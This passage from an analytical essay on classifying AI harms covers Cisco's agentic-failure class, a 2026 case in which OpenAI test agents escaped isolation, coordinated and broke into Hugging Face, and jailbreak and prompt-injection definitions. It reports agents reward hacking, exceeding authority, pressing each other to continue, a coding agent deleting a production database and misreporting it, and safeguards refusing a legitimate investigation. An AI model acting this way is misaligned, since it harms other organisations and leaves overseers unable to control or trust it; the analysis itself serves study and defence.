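They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project is due today and that the details are attached. An honest colleague could write the same words. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal doesn't need to show it to the model. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

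Disinformation presents a similar problem. Even if a model refused every request for a false statement, someone could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

Their third example is biological weapons. They argue that information about pathogens is already easy to find, and that the hard part is the laboratory work, most of which involves general questions about biology. Their claim that models add little was about the models of early 2024 and may not hold for later ones. But a better model would, if anything, make the ambiguity worse, because a more useful answer to a general question helps both a vaccine researcher and someone making a weapon.

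Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, met this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

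Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is wrong whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse requests for it. They also make an exception for reproducing memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think many developers are right to refuse all requests for nude images, because the loss to legitimate users is bearable, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

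Their correction helps explain what a content category is for. A developer that bans a category blocks some harmless requests in order to stop harmful ones that look the same. The ban can be sensible even if most of the outputs it prevents would have hurt nobody. Breaking a provider's content policy is therefore different from harming someone, although the usual definition of a harmful output covers both. An evaluator can check for a policy violation by comparing the output with the policy, but whether the output harms anyone may depend on what someone does with it weeks later.

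O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not think training models to refuse is useless. They mainly want defences against misuse to sit elsewhere, such as in the email scanners that already catch phishing. O'Keefe's position seems the better general rule, and under it, phishing defences would belong in the surrounding system.

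Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly concerns misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents. They make an exception for cases where people rely too much on flawed medical or legal advice, because they think studying the model itself makes sense there. The wrong dose is one such case. A model that often gets doses wrong is a poor source of advice in any setting, and a tester can discover this without knowing who will ask.

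How much harm the error does still depends on context. The same dose may be right for a twelve-year-old and far too much for a toddler, and a nurse is more likely than a tired parent to notice the mistake. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions that deal with different parts of this problem. Traditional safety engineers do what the paper calls "downstream" work. They assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. Work on the most advanced models is mostly "upstream", meaning that it considers what a model might do, such as explain how to make a bomb, before anyone has chosen a particular use for it. A list of content categories is an upstream tool, so downstream engineers still have to assess who will use the system and whom its errors could harm.

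### Cisco's class for agents that diverge

Agents are a further difficulty for classification because they can cause harm without producing any objectionable text. Cisco's 2025 taxonomy had a hierarchy of technical threats and a list of harmful content, but neither had an obvious place for an agent that did something destructive on its own. In September 2026, Cisco announced a second version in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*. The new version merged jailbreaks with prompt injection and added a class called Agentic Autonomy Failures.

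The new class has three main divisions. An agent shows excessive agency when it exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool unrelated to its task. It shows goal drift when it changes course on its own, perhaps by adding unauthorised work or gradually abandoning its limits over a long session. Reward hacking means pursuing the appearance of success, for instance by gaming a metric or evading a check on the work, as when an agent deletes a failing test so that its code seems to pass.

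Cisco separates these failures from hijacking by asking where the agent's new direction came from. If it came from a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document, the case belongs under Goal Hijacking. If investigators can identify no outside instruction and the agent is pursuing a materially different objective, they should record goal drift. Suppose an assistant whose job is to summarise invoices starts to pay them. This is hijacking if one of the invoices contained the words "pay this at once", and goal drift if investigators can find no such instruction from any outside source.

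Cisco distinguishes hijacking from drift because they call for different controls. A company worried about hijacking might stop its assistant from treating the text of an invoice as an instruction. That would do little about drift, which requires limits on what the assistant can do and a person to approve payments.

The word "identifiable" is the weak point because it makes the class depend on how much investigators can find, so a hijacking that leaves no trace would count as drift. A planted backdoor could easily cause this mistake, because the poisoned examples would be in the training data, where investigators of a single incident are unlikely to look. Analysts should therefore treat a finding of drift as provisional, since they reach it by ruling out the alternatives.

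Cisco has also written detailed rules for hard cases, which tell reviewers to consider everything the agent did, not just one message. A brief lapse that the agent corrects by itself counts differently from one that continues until it does harm. If a user has to step in, the agent has not corrected itself. When someone fully restores the system, the company may remove the label for a harmful outcome, but the breach of authority stays on the record. These rules make the judgement more repeatable than a bare definition would, although Cisco's announcement includes no figures on how often reviewers agree.

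Adding the new class commits Cisco to the view that a threat can exist without an attacker. The class fits oddly in a scheme organized by attackers' objectives, because nobody outside the system has an objective here.

### The deleted database

The deleted-database case has a real counterpart. In July 2025, according to Cisco, an AI coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. It did so despite repeated instructions to make no changes, then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed.

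Cisco classifies this as excessive agency, because the agent exceeded its authority and ignored an order to stop, with no attacker or exploit involved. The incident also meets NIST's definition of a threat, because the agent destroyed information without authorisation. It is less clear which of NIST's four types of threat source applies. The closest is a failure of software that the organisation controls, but that category suggests a program that crashes or wears out its disk, whereas this agent carried out a working command that its users had forbidden.

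The false report was itself a harmful output within the larger failure, because a company that believed it might have given up on data that it could have restored. A content filter would have had no reason to block the statement that a deletion was permanent, since the same statement would have been true and useful about many other databases. Cisco warns that failures of autonomy will probably not set off safeguards that look for unsafe content.

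Denying the agent permission to delete anything would have prevented the deletion, whether it came from the agent's own error or a hijacker's instruction. An investigator still needs to know which it was, because after a hijacking the company has to find the document that carried the instruction. Here the error was the agent's own, so the company had only the agent and its permissions to examine.

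### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruder that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026 turned out to be a group of OpenAI agents. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent had to use could not give it the access it needed.

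OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The 198 unsolved tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among them.

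OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by looking up solutions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's own account partly supports METR's view. Most of the agents already had the flag, but had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents broke into another company's systems without raising their scores.

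METR's figures are approximate, but an error of a hundred agents either way would not change how anyone classifies the event. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions.

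It is harder to say whether the event had an attacker. OpenAI says the agents took actions "that no human directed". Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, the transcripts show that some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on, one of them after noting that it was "arguably unauthorized". Others refused to take part.

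This was not a crime by Schön's standard, which requires intent to harm. Howard and Longstaff require only intentional steps towards an unauthorised result, so it was an attack by their definition if a program can intend anything. That philosophical question may stay open for a long time, and a security team has to respond to an intruder in its network before it is settled.

Cisco classifies the incident as both reward hacking and excessive agency. That is reasonable for the group as a whole, but the test for hijacking gives a different result for some individual agents. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped on the grounds that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. For the first agent, this was an outside instruction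 that arrived through a tool, which Cisco's rule would place under Goal Hijacking. An analyst who treats the group as one system would find no hijacker, because no instruction came from outside the group.

OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, including agents adopting goals from other agents and persisting on tasks that seemed impossible. Persistence alone does not obviously fit any of Cisco's three divisions, because an agent could keep trying for days without exceeding its authority, changing its goal or cheating. In this incident, persistence mattered because it led some agents to use increasingly risky methods.

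The setting made a large difference, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also estimates that its existing monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These figures are the company's own and were produced with hindsight, but they suggest that assessing the model alone would have missed much of what went wrong. OpenAI is also changing the training so that agents learn to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions. This response fits O'Keefe's view that safety work belongs in both the model and its setting.

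### Whose system failed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in it. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, and it had a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it did not know whose system was responsible. It thought the intruder might be using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one, and it reported the incident to law enforcement.

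Its first guesses about the culprit were wrong, but it was right to classify the incident as an intrusion, because someone else's software had entered its network without permission. It responded as it would have to any intruder, by closing the weakness, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures for such cases, including minimal permissions and credentials that expire quickly, whether the operator is a person or a model.

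For OpenAI, the incident was a failure of its own system. The company filed its first public statement, on 21 July, under "Security". By late August, it had concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article. The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own network, gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters.

| System described | What happened | Suitable class |
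|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | They tried to cheat on a test and exceeded their authority | Failure of agent autonomy |
| OpenAI's research network | The company's own agents took control of part of it | Security breach from inside |
| Hugging Face's platform | Another company's agents entered it and copied private data | Security breach from outside |

Distinguishing safety from security by what is at risk works well here, provided the analyst says which system is meant. The incident was a safety failure of OpenAI's system, which harmed its surroundings, and a security failure of Hugging Face's system, which was harmed from outside. Distinguishing them by cause works less well. If a security failure requires malice and the agents had none, then Hugging Face suffered an accident that was outside its security team's responsibility, a conclusion few security teams would accept.

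The same problem will probably recur. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious. A shared log would need a field for the system that each entry describes. Without it, someone who found the July break-in under "outside attacker" in Hugging Face's records and "no outside attacker" in OpenAI's might reasonably count it as two events, or conclude that one company had made a mistake.

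## Whether a jailbreak is a breach of integrity

The agents that broke into Hugging Face entered machines that OpenAI had no right to use, whereas a user who jailbreaks a chatbot types into an interface that the company provides. The jailbreak leaves the model's weights, code and stored data unchanged. If it still breaches integrity, it belongs with evasion and poisoning in a taxonomy of attacks. Otherwise, the taxonomy needs a separate class for jailbreaks or a good reason to leave them out.

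### The argument in steps

Qi and colleagues count jailbreaks as breaches of integrity. They apply "integrity" to a system's functions as well as its data, and more advanced systems have more functions to protect. An image classifier only has to classify images, but a chatbot also has to decline some requests. In their view, a jailbreak breaches the integrity of the safeguard because it stops the safeguard from preventing harmful behaviour.

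Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A system has integrity when it performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation.
2. Refusing certain requests is part of the intended function of a model with safeguards.
3. A jailbreak defeats the refusal by manipulating the input.
4. The user has no authority to manipulate the input in that way.

If all four premises are true, a jailbreak breaches integrity. Qi and colleagues do not state the fourth separately, but the argument depends on it because the definition rules out only unauthorised manipulation.

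The first premise could count any failure to perform the intended function as a loss of integrity, or only failures caused by unauthorised manipulation. The wrong dose is a loss of integrity on the first reading, because the company meant its chatbot to give correct doses, but not on the second. The second reading suits Qi and colleagues better, because they present integrity as something that adversaries threaten. But it has an odd result. If someone asks for weapon instructions in plain words and the model answers, its integrity is intact even though the safeguard failed, because nobody manipulated it.

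The third premise is the least problematic, because a jailbreak by definition gets around a safeguard through the input. But applying the premise to jailbreaks stretches the word "manipulate". Someone who alters a stop sign starts with a genuine sign that the system would have read correctly, while a jailbreaker writes the whole input from scratch. The closest equivalent of the genuine sign is the plain request, which the model would have refused.

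### Whether the user lacks permission

If users may type anything, they seem to have permission for every input, including a jailbreak. A jailbreak consists only of typed text, so the user doesn't steal a password or enter a closed part of the system.

But permission to send an input is different from permission to cause whatever results. Vassilev and colleagues compare the language model's single channel for data and instructions to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In a typical case, a website asks for a visitor's name, the visitor types a database command instead, and badly written software runs it. Any visitor may type in the name field, but that doesn't entitle them to delete the customer records.

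The comparison only partly supports premise four. Any command in a name field is out of place because the field is for names, but a chatbot exists to take instructions from its users, so someone has to specify which instructions exceed a user's authority.

The owner is the obvious person whose approval should count. Howard and Longstaff's definition of an attack depends on the owner's approval, which an owner can withhold through a usage policy, a system prompt or the model's training. Vassilev and colleagues say that a system prompt may be "higher-trust" than other input, and they mention research on training models to respect such a ranking. Under such a ranking, users may ask for anything but may not overrule the owner. The weapon request is fairly clearly an attempt to overrule the owner, because the developer trained the model to withhold the instructions and the user set out to get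 them anyway.

It is less clear whether provoking a chatbot into a slur breaches its integrity. The company may dislike the slur without ever having forbidden users to goad the chatbot. If it calls the behaviour unauthorised only after a screenshot spreads, then whether the user was authorised depends on how embarrassed the company is.

Owners can also permit jailbreaks. A tester hired by the company may type the same words as a criminal and get the same answer without breaching anything. An analyst who has only the transcript can't tell the two apart, which is a reason to keep a record of who had permission for what. The same problem is familiar in security, where companies pay people to break into their networks.

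The question is harder when the developer and the deploying company disagree. Suppose a poisons advice service uses the system prompt to tell its chatbot to discuss lethal doses with nurses, but the model still refuses because of the developer's training. A nurse who rewords the question until the model answers has permission from the service but not from the developer. We can't apply premise four to this case without first deciding whose permission counts.

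### A function or a tendency

Another objection is that refusal is only a tendency of the model, which makes it a poor candidate for an intended function. Qi and colleagues describe how developers produce this tendency by collecting a large set of requests that the model should refuse, then training it further to be less likely to comply with them.

In mathematical terms, let L(θ, x) measure how badly a model with parameters θ handles request x, so that L is high when the model answers a request it should refuse. If D is the set of requests that the developer collected, training looks for parameters that keep the average of L low across D:

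min over θ of the average of L(θ, x), for x in D

Protection against attackers calls for something else. If A is the set of all inputs that an attacker could send, the developer needs parameters that keep even the worst case low:

min over θ of the maximum of L(θ, x), for x in A

Qi and colleagues call the second kind of problem a minimax game, because the defender tries to minimise the largest loss that an adversary can inflict. A good result on the first problem doesn't guarantee a good result on the second. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 collected requests has an excellent average, but an attacker needs only one input that works and can look for it outside the collection.

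Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks exist. Training a model to follow instructions can conflict with training it to refuse, and a model's general training covers many kinds of input that its safety training does not. The unwanted capability usually remains in the model because developers add refusals after the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns useful and harmful abilities together.

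A critic could conclude that a jailbroken model has not malfunctioned. The model had only a tendency to refuse requests for weapon instructions, not a rule against providing them, and the user found an input for which that tendency was weak.

If a statistical tendency can't be an intended function, then evasion attacks on image classifiers don't breach integrity either, and hardly anyone in the field would accept that. A classifier has only a statistical tendency to recognise stop signs, and altering a sign works because that tendency is weak for some images. Vassilev and colleagues class this attack as an integrity violation. "Intended" describes what the owner wants from the system, whatever mechanism the owner uses to get it.

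The two cases still differ in whether people agree on the correct output. Everyone agrees on what a stop sign is, so anyone can check the classifier's answer. Whether a model should refuse a novelist's question about poison is a matter of policy, and two developers may reasonably decide it differently. There is also no agreed standard for how reliably a model should refuse. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model's creator could point to the lack of any settled best practice for guarding against such attacks. A developer might therefore say that it only intended to refuse most requests of a certain kind, in which case the model still performs its intended function when a clever user occasionally succeeds. That would be a weak defence for a company that advertises its safeguards, but a taxonomist needs some statement of what the company intended before applying premise two.

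The claim that a jailbreak breaches integrity is easiest to defend when the safeguard is a separate filter that checks the user's request or the model's answer. The filter's only purpose is to block forbidden material, so if it lets weapon instructions through, it has clearly failed. When the model itself is trained to refuse, refusing is one of many things it is supposed to do, and it competes with the others.

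Premise two also means that a model without safeguards can't be breached in this way, because refusing was never part of its function. A company that counted only breaches of integrity could improve its record by removing the safeguards from its models, even though more users would get dangerous answers.

### Models that anyone can retrain

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and train it further until it stops refusing. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention, and list it among attacks that require control of the model. An attacker may also get that control through a service that lets customers retrain a model on the developer's computers.

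The argument from integrity still works for such a service. The developer runs the system, sets the terms and intends the model to refuse, so a customer who trains the refusals away has interfered with the developer's system without permission.

It works badly for someone who retrains a private copy. That person operates the copy and decides what it is for. The retrained copy does what its operator wants, and nobody has changed it against the operator's wishes. The developer's original is untouched. By the first and fourth premises, there is no breach of integrity unless the licence forbids the change. Two people who retrain two models in the same way may therefore be classed differently because their licences differ.

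If the same person uploads the altered copy under the original model's name, and a school installs it expecting it to refuse, the case becomes an integrity attack by almost any definition. The school's system no longer works as the school intended, because of a change that nobody there approved. This resembles the supply-chain attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which someone offers a maliciously designed model for others to build on.

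The weapon instructions are equally dangerous whether they come from the private copy or the hosted model. Integrity concerns the relation between a system and the people entitled to control it, so it has little to do with strangers whom the system might help to kill. A taxonomy that covered misuse only through integrity would miss the use of a private copy, which is one of the more obvious ways to get such help.

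### NIST's fourth attacker goal

NIST added a separate class for misuse to its taxonomy in two steps. The first public draft, which Oprea and Vassilev released for comment in March 2023, had only three attacker objectives, adapted from the triad: availability, integrity and privacy. An integrity attack was one that targeted a model's output and resulted in "incorrect predictions". The draft mentioned chatbots, but the main risk it described for large language models was that they might leak personal information from their training data.

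A jailbreak fits that definition poorly. When the weapon request succeeds, the instructions the model gives may be correct, which makes them more dangerous.

The finished edition came out in January 2024, although it is numbered as a 2023 edition. For systems that classify or predict, Vassilev and colleagues kept the definition about incorrect predictions. For generative systems they added a fourth objective, abuse, in which an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Their examples were promoting hate speech, producing media that incites violence and preparing cyberattacks on a larger scale. They classed a jailbreak as a prompt injection by the user for the purpose of abuse.

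The abuse category, however, also included cases where a third party's planted text made a chatbot act against its own user's interests, for instance by recommending a fraudulent website. Deliberately wrong summaries of documents appeared under both integrity and abuse, so the classes did not meet Howard and Longstaff's criterion of mutual exclusivity.

In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues replaced the abuse category with misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use". These restrictions include system prompts and training that teaches a model to refuse. Wrong summaries and fraudulent recommendations now appear under integrity, which narrows the fourth category and removes the old overlap. The new edition also had co-authors from the American and British government institutes for AI safety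 and security, which may help explain its closer attention to safeguards.

Vassilev and colleagues give a historical reason for the misuse category. As models became more capable, developers added more technical protections against misuse, and these protections gave attackers something new to attack. They add that a taxonomy can include misuse without listing every harm a user might intend, because the methods for getting round restrictions are often much the same for different models and kinds of misuse. A security researcher can therefore study these methods without first deciding which outputs are bad.

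The 2025 edition also changed the definition of an integrity violation, which now requires the system to misperform "against its intended objectives" to suit the attacker. This covers much more than incorrect predictions. On a natural reading, it includes the weapon request, because the user wanted instructions that the developer intended the model to withhold, and made the model supply them.

One could keep the two classes apart by defining a model's objectives as the tasks it is there to do, such as answering questions, and its restrictions as limits on how it does them. A van with a speed limiter has the objective of delivering parcels. If the driver disables the limiter, the van still delivers parcels, only faster. Similarly, a jailbroken chatbot still answers questions, but without the restriction. However, the limiter no longer works, and Qi and colleagues would say that the driver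 has breached the limiter's integrity. So the dispute is partly over whether to assess the integrity of the whole system or of the restriction itself.

Judging by NIST's examples, integrity violations and misuse also differ in who gets hurt. Vassilev and colleagues write that integrity violations let attackers exploit users' trust in a system, while restrictions on use exist, for example, to prevent harm to others. They add that a user may violate integrity by manipulating an agent's tools to compromise the systems behind it. Suppose one customer talks a shop's agent into running a forbidden database command, and another talks it into explaining a poison. Both have got past a restriction, but the first has damaged the shop's own system, while the second has endangered someone outside it. On this reading, NIST's line between integrity and misuse is close to the older distinction between security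 and safety, which is based on what is at risk.

Neither category contains the other, as a few variations on the weapon request show.

| Event | Integrity violation? | Misuse enablement? |
|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a hosted model and gets weapon instructions | Yes, if refusing is one of its objectives | Yes |
| A user asks plainly and the safeguard fails by itself | No, because nobody forced the failure | No, because the user circumvented nothing |
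| A user asks a model that never had safeguards | No | No |
| Someone retrains a private copy until it stops refusing | No, if the licence allows the change | Yes, if the developer still counts as the owner |
| Someone alters a stop sign to fool a car | Yes | No |

The person may get the same weapon instructions in each of the first four rows. A count of how often models give out such instructions would have to include all four, but NIST's two categories together cover only the first and perhaps the fourth.

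Vassilev and colleagues allow one technique to appear under several attacker goals. Jailbreaking also appears under integrity, when a third party uses planted text to replace the owner's instructions. This works well when different attackers use the same technique for different purposes, but less well for the weapon request, where a single attacker with a single purpose fits two of the goals. An organisation that uses the scheme for statistics should either count such an event under both goals or adopt a rule that misuse takes priority.

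### Whether jailbreaks matter if the answers are crude

The critics who dismiss jailbreaks because the answers are crude would consider this argument over definitions irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks on biological weapons support a related objection, that the information is available elsewhere.

Qi and colleagues reply that the safeguard matters in its own right, and their argument is partly conceptual and partly predictive. The conceptual part treats attacking and defending a safeguard as a "self-contained security game", which researchers can study separately from any damage that follows. They accept that a security failure need not cause harm outside the system, and that the hazards from jailbroken models were moderate when they wrote in 2024, but they still count bypassing a safeguard as a security failure.

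This argument answers the critics' objection to the classification, but it doesn't settle which jailbreaks to fix first. A company with three engineers and forty reported jailbreaks will want to know which ones could hurt someone, and a safeguard failed in all forty. The critics' point is about severity, which a report can record separately from the type of failure.

The predictive part of the argument is that people should practise on today's models because later ones will know more. Its strength depends on how far the lessons carry over. Vassilev and colleagues offer some support when they observe that the same methods often serve for different kinds of misuse. A jailbreak that produced only a rude joke may also work for a worse request, so a trivial output is weak evidence that the method is harmless. But developers can protect the most dangerous subjects more heavily, so a reviewer should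 test the method on those subjects before assuming that it does or doesn't work there.

The claim that models have nothing worth withholding is now weaker, at least in computer security. OpenAI's agents, running with fewer safeguards than its public products have, were able to break into Hugging Face. Nobody jailbroke them, and hundreds of agents with tools can do more than a single chatbot answer, so the incident doesn't measure what one user could get from a jailbreak. It does show that some of the abilities that safeguards restrict are no longer crude. The critics' argument may be stronger for weapons that need a laboratory, since the incident provides no evidence about those.

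### How well safeguards hold

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safeguards work much better against plain requests than against deliberate attempts to defeat them. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that models remained "highly vulnerable" to attacks that users make through the prompt. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that later models' AILuminate grades dropped under jailbreak prompts, which points the same way. A lower grade doesn't show how much skill and time a successful attack took. That matters because a safeguard that a teenager can defeat in a minute gives far less protection than one that takes an expert a month, even if both eventually fail.

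Safeguards can also hold when their owner wants them to give way. The refusals that hampered Hugging Face's own investigation are decent evidence that some safeguards stop plain requests in computer security, though they involve one company in one emergency. The much lower rate of attempted break-ins that OpenAI measured in its public ChatGPT set-up is also encouraging, but those agents were acting on their own initiative, with no user trying to persuade them.

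Tests probably overstate how secure a system is. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find, and that a result applies only to the moment of the test. New defences often look powerful until someone designs an attack specifically against them. Unlike some cryptographic methods, the widely used learning algorithms have no mathematical proof of security, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work.

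A second safeguard helps less if it fails on the same attacks as the first. Vassilev and colleagues note that systems for detecting harmful content may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. Suppose that a model's own training and a separate filter each let through one attack in a hundred. If their failures were independent, only one attack in 10,000 would pass both, but if they always failed on the same attacks, one in a hundred would still get through.

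Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise companies to design systems assuming that a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. A company can watch for repeated attempts and ban the accounts responsible, or keep the model away from sensitive data. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that attackers can extract less from the model, but this may make the model worse at general tasks and at recognising harmful content. Removing knowledge from a finished model is less dependable, because attackers have recovered knowledge that developers thought they had removed.

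Removing the knowledge would also separate the breach of integrity from the harm, which usually occur together in a successful jailbreak. A user could defeat the refusal completely and still learn nothing useful about weapons. By Qi and colleagues' argument, the safeguard would have lost its integrity, but the people it was meant to protect would be no worse off.

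## Whether jailbreaks and prompt injection are one kind of attack

If a jailbreak asks for help building a weapon, removing dangerous knowledge from the model might make the request harmless. It would not stop a prompt injection that hides an instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email takes no dangerous knowledge. In both attacks, though, someone makes a model misbehave just by choosing the right words, and people often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. If they are one kind of attack, a taxonomy needs only one class for them, and one team with one set of defences might handle both.

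### Willison's criterion

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. By March 2024 so many people were using it for jailbreaks that he published a way to tell the two apart, which now appears in the collection *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that is possible only when the application joins trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model.

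Willison gives the example of a translation service whose developer places the words "Translate the following from English into French" before whatever the user types. A user who types an instruction to write a pirate poem in Spanish may get the poem, because the model receives both instructions as one piece of text.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, which programmers can reliably prevent by sending the database command and a visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent remedy, and in November 2025 he still did not expect reliable defences soon.

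The comparison explains why he describes injection as an attack on applications. If someone types the weapon request into a bare model with no system prompt, there is no developer's command for the user's text to alter, and the user is instead trying to get past the model's training.

But the criterion can only show that an attack is not prompt injection. Most public chatbots have a system prompt, so they join trusted and untrusted text in every conversation. If that were enough to make an attack an injection, every jailbreak of such a chatbot would also be one. Willison accepts that the two overlap, because developers put some safety rules in the model's training and others in the system prompt. A user who gets past a trained refusal has jailbroken the model, while one who overrides a rule in the system prompt has injected a command. The user may not know which of these happened, since they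 see only that the chatbot complied.

Sander Schulhoff, who runs a prompt-hacking competition, tried to separate the two by what the attack overrides. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, he says he used to consider jailbreaking a subset of injection but changed his mind after a discussion that included Willison. He now defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions in the prompt, whereas a jailbreak bypasses safety mechanisms and can happen without any developer instructions. This distinction works for the translation service but fits the hidden instruction badly, because the email assistant's developer may have written nothing about web pages, and the planted command overrides the user's request.

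### Three questions about an attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks and who is harmed. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, usually to get content that could harm the public. In a prompt injection, a bad actor works against the user's intentions and harms particular users, for example by stealing their data or deleting their files.

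An analyst can turn these definitions into three questions: who attacks, whose instructions the attack overrides, and who suffers.

| Case | Who attacks | Whose instructions the attack overrides | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon request | The user | The developer's | Third parties |
| Hidden instruction | The author of a web page | The user's | The user |
| Web page that carries a jailbreak | The author of the page | The developer's and the user's | The user |
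| User who overrides a system prompt | The user | The deploying company's | Usually the company |

The weapon request and the hidden instruction differ on all three questions, which is a good reason to treat them as separate kinds of attack. The web page that carries a jailbreak has the same attacker and victim as the hidden instruction, but it also overrides the developer's instructions, as the weapon request does. A user's attempt to override a system prompt has only the attacker in common with the weapon request, and nothing in common with the hidden instruction.

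Suppose an attacker wants an email assistant to insult anyone who asks it to summarize the attacker's web page. The assistant's training discourages insults, so the attacker hides a jailbreak in the page. By Willison's definitions, this is both a prompt injection, because the application joined the page to the user's request, and a jailbreak, because the hidden text defeats safety training.

Now suppose a user writes the page herself and asks a chatbot to summarise it, hoping to obtain weapon instructions. The text arrives by the same route, but this time the user is the attacker and gets what she wanted. A taxonomy that classified attacks only by route would group this case with the earlier one, in which the user was the victim.

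Schulhoff's example of a user overriding a system prompt involves a website that recommends books. The user is supposed to describe someone's personality, but instead enters an order to write a threat. Willison and Schulhoff would both call this an injection. Nasr and colleagues' definitions don't quite cover it. It isn't their kind of injection because the user is not the victim, and it doesn't quite fit their definition of a jailbreak because the user thwarts the intentions of the website's owner, who didn't design the model.

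Jailbreaks don't always endanger the public either. Willison (2026) describes research on the encrypted records of model reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to customers. The researchers gave a strong model's record to a weaker model from the same company, then jailbroke the weaker model so that it revealed the contents. As in the weapon request, a user overrode the developer's restrictions, but here the attack harmed the developer by exposing information it meant to keep confidential. After the researchers reported the flaw, they could no longer carry out the attack.

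Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In 2024 someone built a chatbot that searched the documentation of Willison's software before it answered. Asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because its search had found an example in which a user told a model to pretend to be one. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection. It is not an integrity attack by the usual definition, because nobody did it deliberately, but the developer would have to fix the same weakness to stop a deliberate attack.

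People can also disagree about whether an attack overrode anything. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut them off for all customers. According to Anthropic, the government believed that someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The model had refused when researchers asked it to review faulty code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

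Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended. Willison agreed that finding and fixing such faults is a normal part of a programmer's work. Anthropic, however, described the method as a potential narrow jailbreak. Whether the researchers overrode Anthropic's instructions depends on what it meant the model to refuse. If it meant to prevent only attacks, a request for repairs did not override those instructions.

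### How OWASP, NIST and Cisco group them

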